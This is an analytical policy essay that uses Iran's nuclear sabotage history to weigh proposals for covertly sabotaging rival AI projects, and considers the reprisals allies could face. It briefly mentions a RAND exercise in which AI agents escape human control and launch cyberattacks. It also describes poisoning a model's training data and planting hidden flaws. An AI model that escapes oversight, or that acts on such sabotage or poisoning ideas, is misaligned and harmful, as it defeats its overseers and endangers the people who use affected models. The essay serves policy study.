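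The war had not ended by mid-November. American forces were blockading Iran's ports and making limited strikes along its coast, while Iran attacked shipping and demanded recognition of its control over the strait. Iran also refused to give up its nuclear program, according to Babel Street's *Iran Conflict Updates* (2026), which summarizes reports by the Institute for the Study of War. Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that Trump was hinting that quiet diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting.

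America's partners in the Gulf did not choose this war, but they have suffered many of the reprisals because they host American forces. Iran struck American bases, energy plants and data centers in the region. In November, after American strikes on its coastal defenses, it sent a drone against radar equipment at an air base in Bahrain. Iraq moved troops toward Basra because it feared that militias on its territory would attack Kuwait.

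### What the delay bought

If sabotage delayed Iran, it should show up in the time the country needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

| Date | Estimated time to make material for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Under the 2015 nuclear deal | About a year |
| January 2021 | Two or three months |
| November 2021 | Three weeks to a few months |
| October 2023 | Weeks |
| July 2024 | One or two weeks |

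The deal kept Iran's breakout time at about a year. That time was shrinking fastest during the sabotage of 2020 and 2021, which at most slowed the decline. In November 2021 Iran reported about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. According to FOX 9's *Iran latest*, inspectors' more recent figure is 972 pounds, or about 441 kilograms, nearly eighteen times as much. A bomb also requires building the weapon itself, and sabotage may have slowed that work, which is much harder for outsiders to measure.

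Brewer finds that being so close to a bomb mostly made Iran less safe. Iran relied on three deterrents: allied armed groups, missiles, and the option of building a nuclear weapon. In the spring of 2024, its officials openly threatened to build one if Israel attacked the nuclear sites. By the autumn, with Hezbollah shattered and the missiles shown to be inaccurate, the threats had nearly stopped, apparently because Iran's leaders thought they would invite an attack. Meanwhile, Iranian scientists were secretly doing research that would shorten the path to a weapon. American and Israeli intelligence found out, and this became a major reason for the attack in June 2025.

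In Brewer's view, deterrence failed because Iran had weak conventional forces and a nuclear program that was advanced enough to worry its enemies but still vulnerable enough to tempt them to attack. This complicates the case for sabotage, because slowing a program that is already close to the nuclear threshold may only prolong the risk of attack. Stopping a program well short of the threshold avoids that risk.

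An Israeli attack on Iran in 2012 would have faced Hezbollah's rockets and intact Iranian air defenses. By June 2025 Israel had removed most of both, so if sabotage helped postpone the war until then, it made the attack much less dangerous for Israel. Stuxnet's operators could not have planned on this, because it resulted from Hamas's attack in October 2023 and the wars that followed. The Gulf states did not share the benefit. Iran still had missiles and control of the Strait of Hormuz, and it used both once the 2026 war threatened its government's survival.

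Sabotage may also have helped deter Iran from building a bomb. Brewer argues that Iran's leaders doubted they could rush to a bomb before their enemies noticed and attacked. Every explosion at a guarded site was evidence of how much those enemies knew, as Ali Vaez had conceded in 2021. That evidence may have deterred Iran more than the physical damage did.

Open bombing did not clearly delay Iran's program longer than covert sabotage had. *Iran Update, June 25, 2025* (Moore, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) discusses a low-confidence intelligence assessment leaked soon after the American strikes of June 2025. According to news reports, the assessment put the setback at months, while the director of the CIA spoke of years. Analysts had disagreed over a similar range after Stuxnet. Unlike Stuxnet, the bombing wrecked whole plants, but Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent survived in tunnels too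 deep for American bombs. Iran had started building that stockpile five days after the Natanz explosion of April 2021, a step it had already been considering.

### The earlier war that nobody can observe

Nobody can observe whether war would have come sooner if foreign agencies had left Iran's program alone. Supporters of sabotage can point to the years without a war before 2025, and critics can point to the war itself, but both arguments depend on what would have happened without the sabotage.

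Israel's reported pause in sabotage and killings in 2012 provides a rough test. No large attack on the nuclear program is publicly known from then until 2020. If sabotage had been holding back a war, those years should have been dangerous, but they were relatively safe because Iran was negotiating and then observing a deal. The period shows that Israel could go without sabotage for years and not attack, though sabotage may still have been useful at other times.

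Israel came close to striking the nuclear sites in 2012 and considered it again in 2024. Both times, American pressure explains its restraint better than the damage done by sabotage. Sabotage is most likely to have delayed an attack between 2008 and 2010, when Israel was helping to run Stuxnet and had some reason to wait for the results. It may also have brought war closer later, since Iran responded with better centrifuges and higher enrichment, although American sanctions were pushing Iran the same way. Without Stuxnet, Israel might have attacked in 2009, or it might have learned then, rather than in 2012, that its own generals and the United States opposed an attack.

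## Proposals to sabotage AI projects covertly

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments would, and should, threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They were concerned about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at almost every mental task. A country that had it alone might be able to dominate all the others, so the three men expected rivals to cripple the project before it was finished.

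The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to act before a dangerous system exists rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. The record of those efforts is therefore a fair test of the proposal, especially its covert step.

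### The covert step

MAIM is a ladder of increasingly severe measures. The first step after spying is what the original proposal calls "covert operations that degrade training runs" (quoted by Mazarr in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). A training run is the long computation, on thousands of chips, that produces a large AI model. If covert operations do not stop the rival, the attacker moves on to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centers, and possibly to hostilities unrelated to AI.

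In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes a more detailed escalation ladder for Chinese attacks on the United States. It starts with cyberattacks, followed by physical sabotage that nobody claims, the killing of leading researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. By 2025, Iran had faced all of these except nuclear weapons.

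MAIM is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and his colleagues think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become overwhelming, or for the developer to lose control of its own system.

In general terms, a saboteur has five kinds of target.

| Target | What the project would lose | What would help it recover |
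|---|---|---|
| Computation | Time on a training run, or confidence in the result | Saved copies from earlier in the run |
| Data | Quality of the finished model | Clean copies kept elsewhere |
| Chips | Present or future capacity | Stocks, other suppliers, newer models |
| Power | Working time at one site | Other sites |
| Staff | Knowledge, and trust between colleagues | Written records, other experts |

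Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects easy to disrupt. AI data centers cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily, most companies' security is "remarkably lax", and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Proponents want the early steps to slow the rival down and to communicate "rising discomfort", so that it changes course before anyone launches a missile. Secrecy helps with slowing the rival down, but it makes communicating discomfort impossible.

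### Whether the target would notice

fast16 apparently falsified weapons simulations for years without the engineers finding out, but AI developers would be harder to fool. Iran's designers could not test a bomb, and they had few published measurements to compare with their results. An AI developer can test a model at any point in its training and compare its scores with predictions based on smaller models. A modest shortfall might pass for an ordinary disappointment. One large enough to keep a country from superintelligence would set off a search for the cause. Rovner and colleagues describe the same limit for sabotage in general.

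Training runs on thousands of chips suffer hardware faults and software errors all the time, so extra interruptions could look natural for a while, as the extra centrifuge failures caused by Stuxnet did at Natanz. A saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would have to be as patient as Stuxnet's designers were.

Delaney suggests a kind of sabotage that relies on doubt. China might plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim that it had. If American generals could not rule this out, they might refuse to use the model for anything important, which would reduce its military value even if nothing was wrong with it. A false claim takes almost no effort, but China would have to make it credible, probably by revealing something about its access. The developer could then close that route and retrain the model.

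### Who did it, and what they want

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists the conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable and finds most of them missing for AI sabotage. One missing condition is reliable attribution. Radar can show where a missile came from, but advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits of communication. The false flag in Iran, where Mossad officers allegedly posed as Americans, raised the same problem, but with AI, software could do the impersonating.

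Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because it doesn't depend on retaliation. Their argument is correct but limited. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it doesn't know who would carry it out, just as a shipping company will avoid a mined strait without knowing who laid the mines.

But they also write that, if all other communication fails, early escalations "themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". For that to work, the target has to know which line it crossed. Suppose an American company loses a month of training to an unexplained fault. The cause might be China objecting to automated research, Russia objecting to American AI of any kind, a criminal gang, an angry employee or a bad batch of chips. China might want the company to stop one type of research. Russia might accept nothing less than a halt, and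 Delaney thinks it may have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI. A company that guesses wrong could make a major concession and still be attacked.

Announcing red lines in advance would make sabotage easier to interpret. If Beijing had said publicly that it would disrupt any fully automated research, Washington would have a good idea of what an unexplained failure in such a project meant. The MAIM proposal includes this kind of announcement, along with regular talks between the rivals. However, a clearer warning would also make later sabotage harder to deny, because China would already have announced its intention.

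Attribution also matters to the attacker, who has to worry about retaliation even if MAIM does not require any. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings by American generals to show that a threat can deter without a precise red line, since no rival has brought down the American power grid. But if those warnings work, they should also discourage a serious cyberattack on an American data center. The example therefore undermines the claim that a rival would carry out MAIM's threat of sabotage, even though it supports Hendrycks and Khoja on red lines. An attacker would naturally try to avoid retaliation by acting covertly, so deniability probably matters more to MAIM than its defenders allow.

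A government that found its best AI project malfunctioning might have to work out whether a foreign state had tampered with the system or the system was misbehaving by itself. Iran's investigators never had to consider that second possibility. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing the senior members of the National Security Council had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. Attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

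Even a target that fully understood the message might not obey it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can still push a determined rival toward less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection that would otherwise go to research. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a rival or influence its methods, but in making it they concede that the threat may not stop the project.

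### How long the delay would last

The most detailed public estimate comes from one researcher's quantitative model of open attacks on American and Chinese computing capacity. The model gives some idea of how much damage an attacker would have to do, although it does not cover covert sabotage.

The model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software. If a new method halves the computation needed to train the same AI model, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. More computing power also speeds up the research that makes software more efficient. The researcher used forecasts of each country's capacity growth, in which China's share of the world total falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack. The model then removes some of a country's capacity and calculates how much later that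 country reaches a given level of AI.

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing capacity made very little difference to the date, because most of the chips that will matter have not been made yet. A simple example, separate from the model, is a country whose capacity doubles every year and which loses 90 percent of it in an attack but continues construction exactly as planned.

| Time since the attack | Planned capacity | Actual capacity | How far behind schedule |
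|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

The country never gets the lost 90 units back, but they soon become a small part of the total. (The table leaves out the research that the missing chips would have done in the meantime, which the full model includes.)

Attacking the factories that make and package advanced chips produced a peak delay nearly ten times as long. These attacks work best early, when the project still lacks most of the chips it will need and there is least evidence that it is dangerous. By the time the danger is obvious, the developer has most of those chips. Attacking factories and data centers together made the delay shrink more slowly. The most extreme version also destroyed 90 percent of all new capacity every month.

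When these attacks came in the final year before superintelligence, they delayed it by at most three years. Across all cases, the researcher roughly estimates a delay of one to five years.

In the model, the defending government can also respond by giving 90 percent of the surviving chips to its leading developer for use only in research. This nearly cancelled the effect of the combined attack on data centers and factories. After some weaker attacks, the leading project ended up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. If China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, for example, Washington might respond by pooling its chips.

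Several assumptions could make these estimates too low or too high. The model assumes that the defender keeps building on schedule, though investors and insurers might refuse to pay for data centers that a foreign military is destroying. It also assumes that the attacker can destroy several dozen guarded sites in a country with nuclear weapons. It leaves out attacks on staff, data and software, and the researcher accepts that cyberattacks or economic pressure might work better than bombs.

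The results are mostly discouraging for covert sabotage. In the model, openly destroying half of a country's chips barely changes the date, so secretly damaging a few would not either. Spoiling a training run sets developers back by at most the time since the last good copy, plus however long they take to find the problem. That could be months if they are slow, but is unlikely to be years. One advantage of hidden sabotage over bombing is that a government that does not know it is under attack has no reason to pool its chips. Sabotage might also mislead researchers about which methods work, as fast16 may have misled weapons designers. The researchers could then spend a long time on the wrong ideas with all their equipment intact, an effect the model cannot represent.

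Delaney estimates probabilities instead of running a simulation. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The product is about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But his second step already requires the attacks to cause a six-month delay. On that reading, the chance of such a delay is 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. Both figures include every level of escalation up to nuclear weapons, so the chance that covert sabotage alone would cause such a delay must be lower.

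### Whether the attacker could tell

An attacker has to know when to act and whether the action worked. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments would often get the timing wrong. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but advances in algorithms, model design or data efficiency can matter just as much and are hard to detect by satellite. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for considerably less than comparable American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

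Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new design and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold thinks fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely, since the government expects to survive an unnecessary confrontation but not permanent domination. The RAND commentary, which Mazarr quotes, calls the possible result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

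According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Poor intelligence would generally be a problem anyway, but a known policy of sabotage gives every developer another reason to hide its work. After the attack on the centrifuge workshop at Karaj in 2021, Iran removed the inspectors' remaining cameras, and the outside world knew less about its program.

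Judging the results would be harder still. Experts could not agree on how long Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear program, even though inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz, and no inspectors count failed training runs. The saboteur might keep watching through the hidden access it used for the attack, as fast16's sponsor may have done, but it would lose that access once the developer found the intrusion. The developer would also have good reason to lie, either exaggerating the damage to discourage another attack or concealing it to reassure investors.

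Each step of the escalation ladder is supposed to depend on the result of the last. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether sabotage can deny a rival progress at all. It also notes that an attacker unsure whether milder measures work may have to try them to find out whether it needs harsher ones. If the attacker cannot tell whether they worked, it may bomb a project it has already stopped, or hold off while a project it failed to stop continues.

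### Cheaper intrusion

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that a shortage of highly skilled people is part of the reason cyber operations have rarely had lasting strategic effects, and that AI is easing this shortage.

Covert sabotage takes more than access to a network, however. Stuxnet also depended on detailed knowledge of one plant. Sulmeyer also notes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of cyber operations. Easy access would not by itself let them predict what will happen to a particular training run.

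Still, cheap expert labor from AI could ease Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control. A saboteur with a thousand AI assistants to study a system may not need five years. This matters to a dispute about whether MAIM would leave rivals enough time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. They are answering the researcher David Abecassis, who thinks it could take days or weeks. On the old timetable for covert operations, even a year would have been too short unless the saboteur had prepared well in advance. With AI doing much of the work, a few months might be enough, though the developers will also have AI looking for intruders.

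Attackers would also be harder to identify if AI let many more groups carry out skilled break-ins. Analysts suspected governments of building Stuxnet partly because so few organizations could have done it. A longer list of suspects that included companies and criminals would make denial easier and misattribution more likely.

### AI projects and Natanz

A government trying to slow an AI project would have some advantages over the governments that attacked Natanz. Although no international treaty inspectors would be tracking the damage, AI companies have weaker security than a secret nuclear plant, and many of their systems connect to the internet. AI developers are also in a hurry, whereas Langner thought Iran was not, so a three-month delay that meant little to Iran might make a developer lose its lead.

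In most other respects, the AI project is a worse target.

A trained model is a set of files, so unlike a centrifuge, it can be restored from a backup. Its owner can keep copies in several places, and wrecking the computers that trained it then achieves much less. A saboteur therefore has to act before or during training. Because a model can be copied, it can also be stolen. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive without sabotage. Delaney adds that China might still fall behind because it has fewer chips to run the model on.

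In 2021, a single explosion was enough to black out Iran's main enrichment plant, but American AI development is more spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to respond to attacks on their data centers by moving training elsewhere or spreading it over many locations. But Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects vulnerable because a few dozen large sites currently hold most of the world's AI chips.

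Private ownership makes coercion more complicated. At Natanz, the government that lost centrifuges could itself decide to stop enriching, but an American AI company can lose a training run while the decision its attacker wants belongs to Congress, the president or a competitor's board. Sabotaging only one company may also put another in the lead. Tacit collusion to keep an attack quiet is harder too, because a company that discovers an intrusion might treat it as a crime and publish what it finds, as security firms did with Stuxnet, before any president has decided whether silence would be wiser.

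An AI project would probably also recover from sabotage faster than Iran's nuclear program did. Iran took about two months to start making centrifuge parts again after the Karaj attack. AI developers have far more money and are constantly buying better chips from legal suppliers, while Iran had to smuggle much of what it needed.

### Preparing to intervene, or preparing to be attacked

By 2026, American policy researchers were treating the sabotage of a Chinese project as something to plan for. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a scenario exercise on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. The exercise would test when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from developing AGI. The possible measures include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and physical force.

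Much of Stokes's analysis gives reasons against haste. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power, which might be slow or unworkable, and it might not be obvious when AGI had arrived. If so, the case for risky sabotage just before a breakthrough is weaker, because the breakthrough would not decide the contest and nobody could be sure it was about to happen. CNAS also wants better tracking of China's progress, preparations to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, and diplomatic channels on AI with both China and American allies. An exercise would at least force officials to say in advance what evidence they would need before acting.

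Others would rather make sabotage pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr similarly recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, and wants Washington and Beijing to formally promise not to attack each other's projects. In Mazarr's account, nuclear peace rested on each side knowing it could not get away with striking first, and MAIM does the opposite by making a first strike the policy.

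The two approaches are hard to combine, because MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They say a state that hardens its projects while refusing transparency and talks would confirm its "belligerent intentions". Delaney lists measures that a supporter of MAIM might recommend, including building data centers in remote places, where a rival could destroy them with less loss of life, and not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity.

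That last recommendation is the hardest to defend. A company cannot leave its network open only to Chinese intelligence officers trying to preserve the balance of power. Criminals could use the same openings, and so could a government that wanted to steal the model and race ahead with it. Hendrycks and his colleagues also want to keep advanced AI away from terrorists, which requires much of the security that would make covert sabotage difficult. But resilience to sabotage is also risky, because a rival that can no longer slow a project covertly may consider bombing it, as the United States bombed Iran's buried plant at Fordow.

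## What covert sabotage of AI would do to allies' fears

A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project would put its allies at risk as well as itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the original MAIM paper, describes a standoff between "major powers" and says it does not advocate attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats mutual sabotage as one possible future, adds that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it. But each side would consist of several governments. The American side would include countries that host American data centers, supply chips or the machines for making them, or share intelligence. An operation against China could expose any of them to reprisals, even if they had not agreed to it.

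### Why sabotage might reassure allies

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) explains why a country that is behind in AI might want somebody to act against a rival. A country without AGI would have no credible guarantee that a rival with AGI would respect its interests or even its territory. Some governments might respond with preventive action, such as export controls, cyberattacks on data centers or, in the extreme case, war, though governments have rarely chosen preventive war in the past.

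A government in East Asia might believe that China is a year away from superintelligence. If it couldn't stop the project by itself, it might fear abandonment, suspecting that Washington would wait too long or make a private deal with Beijing. Taking part in a secret operation against the project would give it some evidence that Washington meant to act, as Stuxnet was supposed to do for Israel.

An ally that fears war more than it fears Chinese AI would benefit too, because it would not have to support an attack publicly. China would find it easier to overlook the damage than Iran did after the 2021 explosion that blacked out Natanz, because it could blame a failed training run on a bad batch of chips.

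Iran's case gives this argument some support, since covert sabotage there drew no known reprisals. But Israel became unwilling to wait once its leaders thought they were about to lose their own chance to attack. An ally worried about superintelligence would face a similar deadline, because it might be powerless once the rival had finished. Delaying the rival by a few months would postpone that deadline but leave the ally no better able to act before it.

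The ally would also have to believe that the sabotage was working. It would have nothing like the inspectors' reports from Natanz, so it would need its own people in the operation or its own access to the rival's network. Getting better evidence would mean letting more people in on the secret.

### Why it might alarm them

During the campaign against Iran, Washington had to worry about one partner acting alone. AI could give it more such partners to worry about. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. In June 2026, only selected organizations had access to it. Most were American, but Britain's AI Security Institute was among them. A government with a model like this would still have to understand its target, but it might no longer need an ally's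 help to break in.

Ukraine's war with Russia shows how hard it is to restrain a partner that has its own weapons. President Trump had spent weeks urging President Zelensky to stop attacking Russian energy infrastructure and blamed Ukraine for record diesel prices in the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). In October 2026 Ukraine widened its campaign to include data centers. Ukraine was fighting for its survival and had more reason than most countries to ignore such advice. But it did so openly, whereas covert sabotage would let an ally agree to hold back and then go ahead anyway.

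If China discovered the sabotage, it might blame the wrong member of the alliance, by mistake, by association or because someone had planted false evidence. In Iran, blame tended to shift from Israel to its more powerful backer. With AI, it could also shift to a weaker ally, because a Chinese government that was sure the United States was responsible might still prefer to punish a smaller country that had helped, or that it could plausibly say had helped.

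Allies would also find it hard to learn what a partner had done with their help. An ally that lent Washington a server or an informer inside a Chinese company could end up like the Dutch intelligence service, which reportedly helped deliver Stuxnet without knowing what it was. Even if Washington showed the ally the code, the ally's experts might not be able to predict what it would do to a training run they had never seen.

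Sabotage could even increase the fear of abandonment that it was meant to relieve. If Iran attacks a Gulf state during an open war, the United States can send interceptors and promise to pay for repairs. If the attack is a reprisal for a covert operation, a public promise of help might look like an admission of American involvement. The United States could invent another reason for the aid, such as a planned arms sale, but the ally would have to trust it to do so, possibly while American officials were publicly denying that they knew the reason for the attack.

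### Where reprisals could land

Iran and Ukraine both attacked data centers during wars in 2026, and each government's forces or leaders acknowledged the attacks. The attacks show where reprisals could land, but not how a covert operation would unfold, because nobody had to work out whether an attack had happened or who was behind it.

In early March, a few days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to companies and governments. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. That month the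 Guards also declared sites in the region linked to 18 American technology companies "legitimate targets", according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In July, Iran claimed that the Guards had hit Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster of AI chips under construction in Abu Dhabi. It is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, says Emirati officials are reconsidering the design. They had planned a single ten-square-mile campus. After the first phase, they will probably spread the data centers around the country instead,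 and they are considering putting some underground or inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a new plan or what it would cost.

The UAE has reason to fear both abandonment and entrapment. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, so it has fewer alternatives if Washington lets it down. The technology also gives Iran a target near an air base that hosts American troops. So far, the UAE seems to be strengthening the project's defenses rather than giving up the project. Host countries may therefore accept a good deal of danger in exchange for advanced AI, though a government that had not started building might be less willing.

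The danger also continues between rounds of fighting. In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the war resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The article notes that no cloud company in the Gulf can reasonably promise customers that the disruption won't happen again. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also predicts that data centers will attract adversaries that want to harm their rivals.

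Ukraine attacked Russian data centers in reprisal for Russian strikes on its own. In late September, Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers, which Moscow claimed were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers in Russia run by Yandex, the country's largest technology company, and two shut down completely. "We always respond in kind," Zelensky told reporters (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). According to Benson (*Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026), Ukraine had not made data centers part of its campaign against Russian business before. By October 23, its drones had also hit sites belonging to the bank Sber and the social network VKontakte (Euronews, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*,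 2026).

A government that caught someone sabotaging its AI might also want to respond in kind. China would take an enormous risk by attacking a data center in Virginia. Attacking an American-owned one in a smaller country might look safer, particularly if China used hackers instead of drones. This is speculation based on two wars. China would have the same reason to prefer an easier target as Ukraine and Iran did, but it has more to lose from escalation.

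Countries that supply chips are exposed in a different way. In the simulation of attacks on computing capacity, strikes on chip factories delayed a rival for much longer than strikes on data centers. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a government could both retaliate and slow its rival down by attacking factories there. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Negele and colleagues count this among Europe's main sources of leverage but warn that the risk of retaliation limits how far Europe can use it. China could retaliate without violence by cutting off materials or closing its market.

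Partners that only share intelligence are harder to identify, until the operation goes wrong. Investigators may trace a stolen password or a recruited engineer to one of these partners before they identify the government that planned the operation, so the ally that contributed least to the sabotage could be the only one they can name.

### How the damage could spread

Cloud companies save money by having many customers share the same buildings, power supplies, networks and control software, so an attack on one customer can easily disrupt the others. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers that back each other up. A careful customer might keep copies in two zones, expecting a fire or power failure to affect only one. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the March strikes knocked out two of the three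 zones in the UAE at the same time, so the standard backup plans failed.

Most AWS customers in the UAE recovered by using backups or by copying data they could still access to other regions. But in September the company gave up on data that existed only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

The Yandex strikes also show that the data centers used to train AI can run everyday services too. The three sites reportedly housed all of the company's supercomputers, which it used to train AI models. Yandex has not disclosed whether any were damaged, although the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Russia would struggle to replace their American chips. Meanwhile, people could not use their email, order taxis or pay for things, and the outages affected retailers, internet providers and an online psychotherapy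 service. AsiaOne cites the Russian news outlet Astra as saying that users in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia lost taxi and banking services. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* also describes disruption outside Russia, and says that repairs would reportedly take months.

Covert sabotage would not set fire to a building, and a skilled attacker might spoil a single training run without affecting anyone else, depending on how they got in. Someone who took over a cloud company's control software could affect customers in many countries, including allied governments. The victims would probably mistake the sabotage for an ordinary outage. Two days after the first strike, Yandex changed its terms to exclude liability for failures caused by drones and other attacks. A company that couldn't prove sabotage would have trouble using such a clause,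 and might have to pay for damage done by its own government or an ally.

Damage can spread through common software even without a shared building. Chatham House recalls a worm that infected more than 200,000 computer systems in 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England until a researcher found a way to stop it. The worm relied on an NSA hacking tool from the same Shadow Brokers leak that contained the name fast16, so British patients suffered partly because the NSA had lost control of the tool.

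Stuxnet could avoid damaging other plants because the equipment at Natanz was unusual, but AI developers are harder to tell apart. Many use the same chips, the same operating system and the same free programs for training models. A saboteur would need some other way to recognize the target, such as the name of a particular machine, which the developer could change at any time.

Copied models are a third way sabotage could reach allies. A saboteur might tamper with a model's training data so that the model makes mistakes in certain situations. If the developer then publishes the model, as DeepSeek did with R1, anyone can download a copy and adapt it. A hospital in Germany could build a tool for reading medical records from a Chinese model that American intelligence had secretly damaged. Further training might remove the flaw, or leave it in place without the hospital noticing.

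No operation of this kind is publicly known. If one happened, the saboteur could not undo it by repairing the original model, because copies would be on computers around the world. Washington could warn its allies not to use the model, but a precise warning would reveal the sabotage, and a vague one would probably sound like an attempt to help American companies.

### An invented example

A small calculation shows why an ally might welcome one covert operation and still object to a campaign. All the numbers here are invented.

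An ally is deciding whether to take part in an attack on a rival's AI project. A reprisal would cost it 100, in whatever units it likes. If it joins an open strike, it has a 50 percent chance of suffering that reprisal, so the expected cost is 50. If it joins a covert operation, there is a 40 percent chance of exposure. After exposure, there is a 30 percent chance of the same reprisal. The expected cost is

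0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12

One covert operation is therefore less than a quarter as dangerous as an open strike. But sabotage usually has to be repeated. Iran, for example, suffered four attacks on its nuclear program in the year from July 2020. The next table assumes that the operations are independent.

| Covert operations | Chance of at least one exposure | Expected cost to the ally |
|---|---|---|
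| 1 | 40% | 12 |
| 2 | 64% | 24 |
| 3 | 78% | 36 |
| 4 | 87% | 48 |
| 5 | 92% | 60 |

By the fifth operation, the secret campaign has a higher expected loss than the open strike, and the rival has almost certainly discovered part of it. An ally that considers each operation separately would never notice this, because each new one adds only 12.

The comparison is fair only if it takes five operations to do as much as one open strike. The total of 60 also assumes that the rival could retaliate more than once. If it would retaliate only once, the figure is 47, because there is a 47 percent chance that at least one of the five operations leads to a reprisal. The campaign would then be about as dangerous as the open strike. Real operations also would not be independent. A developer that finds one intruder will look for others, so a single exposure could raise the risk for every operation still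 running.

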